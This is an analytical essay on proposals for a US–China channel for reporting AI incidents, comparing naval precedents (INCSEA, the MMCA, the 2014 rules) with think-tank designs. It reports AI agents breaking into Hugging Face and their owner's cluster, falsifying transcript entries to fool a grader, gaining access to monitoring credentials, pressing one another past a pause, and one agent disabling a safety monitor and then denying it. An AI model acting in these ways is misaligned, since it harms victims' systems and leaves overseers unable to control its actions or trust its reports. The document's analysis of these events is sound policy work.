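OpenAI's competitors have had similar failures, so one company's carelessness is a poor explanation. Anthropic and Meta both said after the July attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all American, though, so their failures are weaker evidence about Chinese systems.

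A military report would still have to contain something a rival could not read elsewhere. OpenAI published its findings, so the Chinese army can study them without giving anything in return. OpenAI cited intellectual property in removing some details of the model's training and use from METR's report, and an armed force would probably remove more. It could still safely disclose that agents given impossible tasks and a lot of computing time had started looking for ways around the rules, which would be enough for another country's engineers to check their own agents.

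A definition of "incident" could exclude some of the best warnings. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh propose that the two governments notify each other of events that need an urgent, large-scale response. They deliberately leave out slow problems such as gradual model drift. This definition suits emergency messages but would exclude the rise in unauthorised messaging during training, which came weeks before the attack.

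Rivals may also value these reports because an escaped system could threaten both sides. Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, count loss of control among the risks the United States and China share. They point out that President Xi has named "technological loss of control" as a concern, and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Both suggest that Beijing takes the danger seriously, but they do not show that it would tell Washington about a case of its own.

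The July attack partly supports the idea of a shared threat. After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents moved deeper into OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI could end this without Hugging Face's permission or help by shutting down its test, because the models were running on OpenAI's computers. But if a system had copied itself onto servers in several countries, its owner could not lawfully switch off any computers in China or Russia. The owner would then need the rival's help, and could hardly get it without explaining why.

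The two states' interests could also differ sharply. If an American AI agent were damaging only Chinese networks, some officials in Washington might be in no hurry to stop it. Beijing would know this and judge any American warning partly by how soon it came.

### Would an admission weaken deterrence?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect a response too damaging to risk. A government that admits it lost control of an AI system gives rivals a reason to doubt that its forces will respond as ordered. There is little direct evidence about how much this matters for AI, so the argument rests mostly on reasoning and older cases.

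In an invented example, a rival would gain 50 units from seizing an island, and the defender's autonomous boats would inflict 60 units of harm in response. If the rival thinks the boats are 95% likely to work, it expects to lose 57 and stays away. If the defender admits that the boats acted outside its control, and this lowers the rival's estimate to 80%, the rival expects to lose only 48 and attacking becomes worthwhile. But if the defender could also respond with crewed nuclear forces that would do 1,000 units of harm, even an 80% chance of that response would give the rival an expected loss of 800. An admission is therefore dangerous mainly when a defence is only just strong enough and depends heavily on the system that failed.

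A state may also have the opposite fear, that its rival will think its forces work too well. An agent that attacks without orders is frightening because it is capable. The rival might stay farther away from it, which would strengthen deterrence, or might try to destroy it before it acted again. The American false alarm of November 1979 is mildly reassuring, since Brezhnev responded with a private message to Carter. However, that error appeared only on American screens, and nothing entered a Soviet network.

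A more practical danger is that the report would teach the rival how to misuse the agents. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent recognised that it was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system and paused, but another wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. A rival that learned a military's agents behaved like this might send them false instructions. The military would want to fix this weakness before reporting it.

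Fixing the problem may weaken a force more than admitting it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the model responsible. If an army did the same with a model that ran much of its air defence, it would have good reason to hide the resulting gap in its defences. It could still send a short notification about the one system that had escaped its operators' control, without disclosing how many others ran the same model.

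As with other failures, a government has the strongest reason to stay silent when its rival has seen nothing, for example when the agents have moved only through their owner's network, as OpenAI's did after 13 July. Once the agents have entered the rival's network, the rival already suspects an attack, and the government is usually safer admitting the failure and looking careless than staying silent and looking aggressive.

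### "Our system did this without orders"

A rival would find it hard to believe that a system had acted outside its operators' control, and not only because governments may lie about malfunctions. A drone with a broken navigation unit tends to behave oddly, but the agents in the July attack, which OpenAI says no human directed, used stolen passwords, divided the work among themselves and researched ways to falsify their records. An investigator would normally take these as signs of a human plan.

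OpenAI's claim was unusually easy to accept. The company was a customer of Hugging Face with no obvious reason to steal from it, its agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, and outsiders had read the agents' reasoning. The same claim would be harder to accept from a government accused of entering a rival's military network, because it usually has an obvious motive.

Damage to the owner's own systems would be useful evidence that it had lost control. Suppose that agents also attack their owner in 60% of genuine losses of control, while governments that invent such a story stage an attack on themselves only 5% of the time. A rival that had thought the intrusion 50% likely to be deliberate would lower its estimate to about 8% after seeing proof of the damage. A rival that had started at 90% would lower its estimate only to about 43%. In a crisis the rival is more likely to start near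 90%, and to provide the proof, the owner would have to show an enemy that somebody had broken into its secret network.

A system can also act without orders and still leave its owner with much of the responsibility. OpenAI had told its agents to break into software, though not into Hugging Face. It had trained the main model to be highly persistent and had run it with reduced safeguards. A state whose cyber agents left an exercise and attacked a real target would be in a similar position. Its rival could accept that nobody chose the target and still demand compensation. That acceptance may be enough to prevent a war, because a rival that blames recklessness has less reason to expect a second strike.

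Karson and Koh want their proposed channel to carry technical facts and leave out attribution, the question of who is responsible. This is reasonable, since arguments about responsibility could shut the channel down. But a message that a system acted without orders is a statement about responsibility, and in a crisis the rival would need it before the technical facts.

### When the logs are unreliable

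Unlike an investigator of the Patriot shootings, who could assume that the battery had not edited its own records, METR had to consider that OpenAI's agents might have edited theirs. It found that about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. In one case, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests but could not rule out subtler falsifications. The agents' reasoning suggests that the tests were meant to fool the grader rather than people.

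The records were also incomplete. METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. It found no sign that an agent had deleted messages, but agents had gained administrator access to the system holding the board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages. According to Axios, they could also read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

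Many of the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that its analyses often took the viewpoint of the agent under review, and one failed to make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A military investigator with less time and more agents to investigate would face the same difficulty.

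An agent's own account of what it did is also unreliable. In October an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor from a program and then told its user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for why its agents were disabling monitors. A government could therefore pass on a false explanation from its own system in good faith.

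A report is more reliable when it uses records that the system could not reach, especially the victim's. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after detecting the theft. Both companies had also found the same outside account. Neither had to trust the other's logs, because each had found the same details separately. Rival states could compare a few such details without opening their networks to each other.

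Matching records can establish whose system broke in, but not whether anyone ordered it to, because a spy agency that had carried out the attack would hold the same stolen credentials. Evidence about orders has to come from records of the agents' instructions and reasoning, which the owner keeps and the agents may have altered. METR read the transcripts and reported that the instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness in the practice software. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact wording. A government would be at least as reluctant to publish its instructions to a military agent, and a rival might suspect it of writing them after the attack.

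Even investigators with good access can disagree about why agents acted. OpenAI says a main cause of the July attack was the agents' search for solutions online, while METR puts more weight on their attempt to understand the grader. A careful report would therefore separate what outside records confirm, what appears only in the system's logs, and what investigators have inferred about the cause.

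Investigators could test an inferred cause by running the same model again in an isolated replica of the original conditions. METR could not do this with the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, which was a sensible precaution. An armed force that wanted to learn the cause would have to keep a working copy of a system that had already attacked someone, and its rival might well ask it to destroy that copy.

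## Have the United States and China built a working channel?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By early December neither government had said the channel was working. The two countries already had an agreement on safety at sea, rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and a telephone line between their defence ministries, but these have tended to fail when relations were at their worst.

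### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) on 19 January 1998. The American delegation kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War, according to Winkler, who advised the delegation and later wrote about the agreement for the U.S. Naval Institute. Pedrozo, who worked on the negotiations at the Pentagon, says the United States refused China a full incidents-at-sea agreement (INCSEA) because it would have treated the Chinese navy as the equal of the Soviet one and might have helped Chinese admirals win a larger share of the defence budget.

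The MMCA copied INCSEA's private yearly meetings, hosted by each country in turn. It left out the signals that American and Soviet captains used to tell each other what they were about to do, so it provided for joint review but not for notification during an encounter. A group of Pacific navies introduced a shared code of signals in 2000, and 21 navies reaffirmed it in April 2014 at a meeting in Qingdao, China.

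The MMCA's first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, and China held its crew for 11 days, until the American ambassador negotiated their release. The two sides first discussed the collision under the agreement five months after the crisis, at a special meeting in Guam in September, and did so again in Beijing in December.

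Besides disputing who had hit whom, they disagreed about whether American aircraft should be there. Washington said that its aircraft could lawfully fly there. Beijing said that American reconnaissance inside its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, threatened its security. An honest account of the collision could not have settled that disagreement. It would also affect reports about AI, because Beijing might object to an American surveillance drone in the zone even if it was working perfectly, while Washington would see nothing to report.

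The MMCA also covers only part of what happens at sea. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels obstructed the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable. One was a navy ship, two belonged to civilian agencies, and two were commercial cargo ships, whose crews tried to snag the cable the Impeccable was towing. Pedrozo cites such cases as a reason not to sign an INCSEA with China, since an agreement between navies would not bind the other vessels. Civilian agencies and companies can operate drones too, and a channel limited to armed forces would not cover their failures.

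### The 2014 rules of behaviour

On 14 November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, and China's defence minister, Chang Wanquan, signed a memorandum on safe behaviour when their forces meet in the air or at sea. One annex defined terms, and another set rules for ships, including INCSEA's ban on simulating attacks by aiming weapons. An annex on encounters between aircraft followed ten months later. The two countries now had in writing nearly everything that had made INCSEA useful, including the signals agreed at Qingdao.

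Dangerous encounters still continued. Winkler reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to command US forces in the Indo-Pacific, believed Chinese forces had orders to be more aggressive. If he was right, yearly meetings could do as little about that aggression as they did about the Russian passes after 2014.

Winkler also blames publicity. In the 1980s the US Navy stamped papers for the INCSEA reviews "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". An American diplomat who attended two of the reviews recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. This is a rare documented case of a rival admitting fault at such a meeting. Today commanders are more likely to learn of a close pass from social media, and Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying once it was public. Governments would probably be at least as reluctant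 to admit a software failure that was already in the news.

INCSEA also differs in being an agreement between two governments, while the MMCA and the 2014 memorandum are between defence ministries. Winkler thinks this partly explains why China's central government has several times ordered its defence ministry to break off military contacts, usually over Taiwan. The explanation is only partly convincing, because a government that wants to show its anger can suspend either kind of agreement. But to suspend one between governments, officials would at least have to overrule their president's signature rather than a minister's.

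The longest recent break lasted about 20 months. It began in August 2022, when China cancelled several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The cancelled talks included the MMCA meetings, which the two navies had created to discuss dangerous encounters. In November 2023 President Xi promised President Biden that he would reopen military contacts, and the MMCA meetings resumed in Hawaii the following April.

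### Calls that went unanswered

The Defense Telephone Link connects the two defence ministries, but setting up a call on it takes 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh. India took about that long to explain its stray missile in 2022. The link could therefore be used to explain an incident afterwards, but it is too slow to warn the other side while one is happening.

Karson and Koh also report that Beijing left calls unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the Hainan collision in 2001. Those calls went over a separate hotline between the two capitals, as the defence ministries did not agree to set up their own line until 2008. President Clinton did speak to President Jiang by telephone about a week after the 1999 bombing.

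In 1999 the Americans said they had bombed the Chinese embassy by mistake because they had used faulty maps. Three Chinese journalists had died, and Chinese officials rejected the explanation. A government reporting an unintended engagement caused by an AI failure would have to give a similar explanation to a rival that was just as angry and distrustful, and the rival might refuse the call in protest at the incident.

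Karson and Koh say the defence line went unused during Pelosi's visit in 2022 and again when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023. The evidence is stronger for the balloon. The Pentagon said it had asked for a call between the defence ministers on the day it shot the balloon down, and that China had declined. China's defence ministry replied that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Karson and Koh concede that China never formally suspended the line in 2022, but they infer from the many related talks Beijing cancelled that it was unusable.

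The equipment did not fail in any of these cases. Even with a faster line and better technical experts at each end, the government receiving the call would still have to be willing to answer.

### From Beijing to Manhattan

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks about AI. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The last official talks on the subject had taken place in Geneva in May 2024. Xiao, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

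Economic officials then took charge of the subject. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side at talks in September. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the two countries' trade negotiating teams were now handling AI, and said this was because they met relatively often and had stable contact. The choice was sensible given how often Beijing has cancelled military talks, but its drawback is that trade negotiators do not run air defences or supervise drones.

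Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that might affect national security. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and the two sides left American controls on chip exports out of the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent said he wanted the countries to move "from opaque to more transparency", but he did not specify which agencies would run the system or what would trigger an alert, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Neither government had publicly endorsed the military hotline that American and Chinese experts proposed the same month.

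Bessent made his proposal two days after CNN's story about the Chinese cargo ship. Neither government is known to have connected the two. The commentary published by Huxiu suggests a link by placing the dates side by side, but this is weak evidence. The governments had agreed on AI talks in May, and American officials were planning the September round by July. Some of those officials may have known about the near miss since the spring, so it could have influenced them without either side mentioning it.

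### Two versions of one agreement

The White House announced the results of Xi's state visit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on the evening of 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. The two texts are nearly identical on AI. Each announces a dialogue about risks and benefits, sets the next exchange for November ("by November" in the White House text), and includes one sentence in which the countries agree to establish a channel for incidents.

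The most obvious difference between the American and Chinese texts is what they call the incidents. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI incidents", although China's foreign ministry said it respected the American term, according to Huxiu.

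This probably makes no practical difference while "super intelligence" is only a new label for AI, but it could matter if officials later took the term literally. A drone's image-recognition software is far from superintelligent, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting a failure of that software could say that the agreement did not apply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence again in November but did not discuss a definition.

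Neither side's sentence about the channel defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, names an office to receive reports, or mentions armed forces. The Chinese text covers the two militaries in a separate paragraph after the eight numbered items. There, they agree to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible, but the paragraph does not mention AI.

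Xi had called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises, according to the headline of Geo News' *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026). Beijing therefore seems willing to discuss both AI incidents and military crises, but in separate talks. The layout of a one-page statement is weak evidence of that separation, since different ministries may have supplied different paragraphs. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

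### Who decides what is serious

The fullest Chinese discussion of the channel is the Huxiu commentary of 28 September, written by a technology columnist rather than an official. Citing American press reports, the columnist says a government would report an event only if it posed a serious threat to national security. Examples include an AI system that goes out of control and causes damage, an event linked to nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, a technology leak, and an attack on critical infrastructure.

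The commentary's writer points out that the agreement does not specify whether each government would decide for itself if a threat was serious or both would decide together. He or she attributes China's repeated insistence on reciprocity to a fear that the United States will define a serious threat alone. The United States could then use the line to pressure China whenever it liked, rather than for two-way communication.

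The examples make the fear understandable. Earlier in September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models to train their own. If a "leak of technology" counted as an incident, Washington could use the channel to demand explanations from Beijing about those companies. American and Soviet officers also used INCSEA to complain, but about breaches of rules that both navies had accepted.

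Letting each government judge for itself would remove that danger but leave both free to stay silent, as Moscow did about its false missile alarm in 1983. The two governments can judge an incident jointly only if both already know about it. They could agree beforehand on a list of reportable events, but the Huxiu writer points out that no such list exists. The writer adds that no third party could inspect either side's records, so everyone else would have to rely on the government that had an accident to learn how bad it was.

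Chinese ministries were cautious about the hotline at first. When reporters asked about Bessent's statement that the two sides had agreed on an emergency contact, the foreign ministry referred them to the responsible departments, according to Huxiu. The commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had held their first formal AI talks within the trade negotiations. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the hotline was still a concept. The foreign ministry's own text of 26 September says that both countries agree to establish the channel, so Huxiu goes too far in concluding that China had accepted the dialogue but not the hotline. But no Chinese agency has publicly taken responsibility for the hotline.

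Beyond China's 2025 emergency plan, Xi has repeatedly called for domestic systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, according to Karson and Koh. They describe the Cyberspace Administration of China as the country's main AI regulator, which assesses the security of models before companies release them. It could plausibly supply information about a failure at a Chinese AI company, but as a civilian regulator it would have no obvious way of learning that an army drone had attacked the wrong target. Karson and Koh concede that neither China nor the United States has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents, even domestically.

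Xi's public remarks also suggest a focus on civilian dangers. He told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly guard against the "misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Misuse by criminals or terrorists is the easiest AI risk for rivals to discuss, because neither has to admit that its own weapons failed.

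### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to share model-testing methods and set up direct alerts about serious incidents.

A week later there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. The question of what to do after an alert may be the most neglected.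 A message that an approaching drone is malfunctioning is useful to an air-defence commander only if the commander has orders for how to treat such a drone.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It mentions neither the incident channel nor the military memorandum. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global AI regulation the same day. His position does not rule out a channel between the two countries, because such a channel need not restrict what either of them builds.

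The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Even if Bessent described the agreement accurately, it would not have prevented the near miss with the cargo ship, because people made every decision in that case. It also would not require either government to tell the other when a system had acted without a human.

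The separate military memorandum had not made much progress either. *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* ("The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents"; Tserkovny, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that negotiations were moving slowly four days before the summit because of divisions inside the US administration. The two sides were trying to finish the memorandum before Shenzhen, but no signing had been announced by early December.

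### What the channel does so far

The two governments have promised to notify each other through the new channel. No public record shows that either has sent a message over it, or that anyone is assigned to answer one. The agreement does not require a later report on what went wrong. The two governments could come to use the AI dialogue to review incidents jointly, but its stated subject is risks and benefits in general, and neither has said it will cover past incidents. The MMCA still provides regular meetings about military encounters, when Beijing allows them.

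It is also unclear whether the channel covers military incidents. Bessent originally described it as covering incidents that might affect national security, which is broad enough to include them, and neither government has said that it excludes them. But economic officials negotiated the channel, and the Chinese text treats military crises separately from AI. Unless the governments clarify this, either could decide after an accident that the arrangement for military crises applies instead, or that neither does.

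Suppose the US Navy lost control of an uncrewed patrol boat at night, 30 kilometres from a Chinese naval base. If the Treasury were running the American end of the channel, the Pentagon would first have to tell it about the boat. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. If it was, they would have to reach a Chinese counterpart, who would have to find the officer watching the boat on radar. A call on the Defense Telephone Link would take two days to arrange. The signals that the Pacific navies agreed on would be quick, but the boat would have no captain to send or answer them. The fastest way to warn the base might still be for an American officer in Beijing to telephone someone he already knew, who might not answer.

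## How could an exchange be designed?

The United States and China have promised each other a channel for AI incidents, but have not decided what messages it would carry. Since 2021, researchers at American think tanks have published several designs, which differ on what governments should report, how quickly they should report it and which officials should handle the reports.

### Rules for machines that meet

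In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near a rival's forces. Their models are INCSEA and maritime prize law, which, beginning in the 12th century, governed which ships a captain could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves and how captors had to treat captured crews. Like a drone without a radio link, a captain far from home could not ask for orders.

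States could agree to tell each other before sending autonomous systems into a disputed area. Each side would judge the other's systems by their behavior rather than their code, and officers from both sides would discuss questions about that behavior. They might also have a hotline for incidents in progress.

Ideally, a state that broke the rules would hurt itself. A government could announce, for example, that its autonomous ships will fire back if attacked but will never fire first. If every navy did the same, autonomous ships would probably not start a fight. But the CNAS paper also describes how prize law failed in the First World War. Submarines could comply with it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so navies turned to unrestricted submarine warfare. Navies would be similarly tempted to break a rule against firing first if their autonomous boats fought best by shooting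 first.

The rule also depends on machines correctly detecting when they have been fired on. If one ship's software misidentifies a signal flare as a missile and fires, the other ship will detect a real attack and fire back, even though both systems followed their programming.

Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, urged governments to make such an agreement early, while military AI was still new enough for rules to shape it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, returned to the idea after two years in a senior Pentagon post. He thinks INCSEA only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, and that a version for autonomous systems would work best in peacetime. He argues that it could still help, because it is hard for a state to signal that a software failure was an accident. However, the agreement would not oblige the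 system's owner to explain why the software failed.

### A signal for loss of control

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, studied uncrewed ships and aircraft in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). He wants agreements to focus on things rivals can check, because states that distrust each other will otherwise suspect violations that may not have happened. A rival can often see where a craft is, how it moves and how its owner has marked it, but cannot easily tell whether a person is steering, what would make the craft open fire, or which country operates it.

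Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, proposed that each side tell the other when an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. This claim is hard to check because the rival cannot see into the owner's control room. The owner could make it more believable by adding a prediction. Many drones follow a preset routine when they lose contact, so the owner could say, for example, that the drone will circle for 40 minutes and then fly home by a certain route, and the rival could watch whether it did. But an owner whose software has failed in some new way would have no prediction to offer.

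Ships already have a signal for a similar problem. Under the international collision regulations, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required because of exceptional circumstances shows two red lights at night, one above the other. An uncrewed boat could switch on such lights automatically when it lost contact with its operators. But it could signal only the faults it detected, which would not include its software mistaking a warship for a fishing boat.

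Shugart would begin with a unilateral declaration by the United States, coordinated if possible with similar steps by nine allies and partners. The declaration would extend American compliance with the 2014 US–China rules of behaviour to uncrewed craft. As written, those rules appear to exclude uncrewed warships. They include an instruction to commanders not to shine lasers at people, but no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its controls. The two countries would then negotiate small amendments, and later a fuller agreement that included notice of loss of control.

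Shugart concedes that China might become more suspicious if the United States set the rules by moving first. Even so, his sequence should perhaps begin with notices that a state has lost control of a system. A state that reports its own runaway drone benefits as soon as the rival holds its fire, even if the rival never reports one. It would get nothing back for the information it gave away if it alone disclosed hidden near misses.

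Either side could suspend most of the measures at any time, but not a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. A simulated crisis suggested that governments might set the measures aside in a real one. They might even use drones to pressure each other without risking lives. Shugart therefore expects the measures to be most useful in normal times, when they could make a crisis less likely.

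### An emergency line and a standing dialogue

The think tank IAPS published two proposals in 2026, and Karson Elmgren worked on both. In the first, Elmgren and Koh describe a line for urgent messages between the American and Chinese governments. Officials would also use it for routine messages, so that they would already know the procedure in an emergency.

The US State Department could run its end of the line together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with leading AI developers. China's foreign ministry could run its end with the Cyberspace Administration. Both governments would use a standard message template, which they could adapt from existing civilian databases of AI incidents.

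In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose regular meetings modelled partly on the MMCA. Officials would agree on definitions, share information about risks and incidents, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee civilian and military subgroups that included technical officials and people from industry. For military AI in the physical world, such as drones, the two countries would adapt the MMCA and their other defence channels, and would have to make the Defense Telephone Link much faster.

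The two IAPS proposals fit together, since the line could carry the warning and the dialogue could examine the cause.

**The four proposals compared**

| | What governments share | Who deals with whom | When | What limits the risk to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2021 | Planned deployments; answers about how machines behaved | Armed forces with armed forces | Before a deployment, and during an incident if there is a hotline | The code stays secret |
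| Shugart, 2024 | Notice that a craft is out of control | Armed forces with armed forces | While it is out of control | Either side can suspend most measures |
| Karson and Koh, 2026 | Technical facts about an urgent incident | Civilian agencies with civilian agencies | During the emergency | Messages are voluntary and leave out blame |
| Godek and Elmgren, 2026 | Information on risks and incidents, with reviews | Civilian and military subgroups on each side | At regular meetings, with separate procedures for notification | The scope stays narrow |

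### Soldiers or civilians?

Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they expect military contacts to be especially vulnerable when relations worsen. China's repeated cancellations of MMCA meetings support this expectation. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a call that the Chinese military did not connect and warns that an AI hotline could also go unused. Civilian agencies also know the companies that build the models. If a fault came from a commercial product, an agency could warn a rival about the fault without revealing which military unit had been using the product.

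The case for military hosts is that a warning about a drone has to reach the people who might shoot it down, and each civilian office along the way could delay or garble it. A diplomat also cannot vouch for what a drone was ordered to do without asking its operators.

A State Department official directs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with other governments. The deputy is a senior officer on active duty, traditionally from the Air Force. Karson and Koh suggest a similar AI centre with a deputy from CAISI. If that centre handled military incidents, it would make sense to include a military officer as well.

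Finding any host for the exchange may be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies that help govern advanced AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy with China. China also divides responsibility among several bodies, including the foreign ministry, the security services and the military. A foreign officer with an urgent message needs one telephone number, and whether a soldier or a civilian answers matters less than whether that person can reach the right commander.

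### Two governments or many?

Karson and Koh want a bilateral line because two governments can agree more quickly than twenty, with fewer unrelated disputes getting in the way. But the United States and China are not the only countries with drones in the western Pacific. If each pair of the 21 navies that reaffirmed the shared signals code in 2014 wanted its own agreement, they would need 210 agreements (21 × 20 ÷ 2). A drone might also come down before its finder had worked out whose it was, and therefore which agreement applied.

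According to Shugart's CNAS study, Beijing tends to prefer multilateral verification and fears that bilateral checks would favour the stronger side. It also tends to see trust as a precondition for verification, whereas Western governments hope that verification will create trust. Beijing might therefore reject a proposal that began with American and Chinese officers examining each other's logs, even if both sides disclosed the same amount.

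The United States and China borrowed the larger group's signals code for their own memorandum. In a similar compromise, a larger group could agree on a reporting form and a signal for loss of control, and each pair of rivals could decide how much detail to exchange.

A third party could collect reports from two states or many. It could pass on messages when the governments were not speaking, and might be able to hide which state had sent a report if enough states contributed. But it would add delay and create another place from which secrets could leak. The 2021, 2024 and 2026 proposals rely mainly on direct contact, which is better for anything urgent.

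A third party could hold a sealed copy of a drone's log so that the owner could not rewrite it before a review. Two rivals could get the same protection without a third party by using a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long log from its hash. If the owner sent the rival a hash within an hour of a collision, the rival could check the log against it months later and confirm that the owner had not altered the log since then, though not that the log was accurate to begin with.

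A hash also could not show what a commander intended. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking to give their companies an advantage. According to ChinaTalk, that promise failed partly because neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". A third party would also struggle to judge it, because neither military is likely to let outsiders interview its commanders.

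### What counts, and who must report it

Karson and Koh chose the word "notification" for their line because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands. They want it to be voluntary and to impose no enforceable commitments. A government gives up little by joining such a scheme, and its rival has less reason to demand concessions in return. A broken commitment can also be worse than none, because, the CNAS study warns, a state in a crisis could treat the other side's violation of an agreement as a justification for escalating.

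Under a voluntary scheme, silence could mean either that nothing has happened or that a government has chosen not to report an incident. If reporting is mandatory, a state that stays silent about a known collision breaches the agreement, and its rival can complain. A duty to report also helps officials at home, who can tell reluctant colleagues that the country has promised to do so. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued for combining mandatory and voluntary reports in civilian AI. Rivals could require reports of incidents between their forces, since both sides would know about them, and leave reports of internal incidents voluntary.

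Whatever design they choose, the two governments have to agree on what counts as an incident. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has called for mutual exchanges on safety-incident reporting, but *China, US launch AI dialogue* quotes her as writing that China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) finds that even civilian definitions of AI incidents are inconsistent and unclear.

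Karson and Koh's definition covers only urgent, large-scale emergencies. It excludes "clearly adversarial" incidents that have been attributed to a state, which they leave to other channels. This exclusion would be awkward for military drones. When a drone approaches a warship, the captain does not yet know whether the approach is adversarial, and a notification would be meant to help the captain find out.

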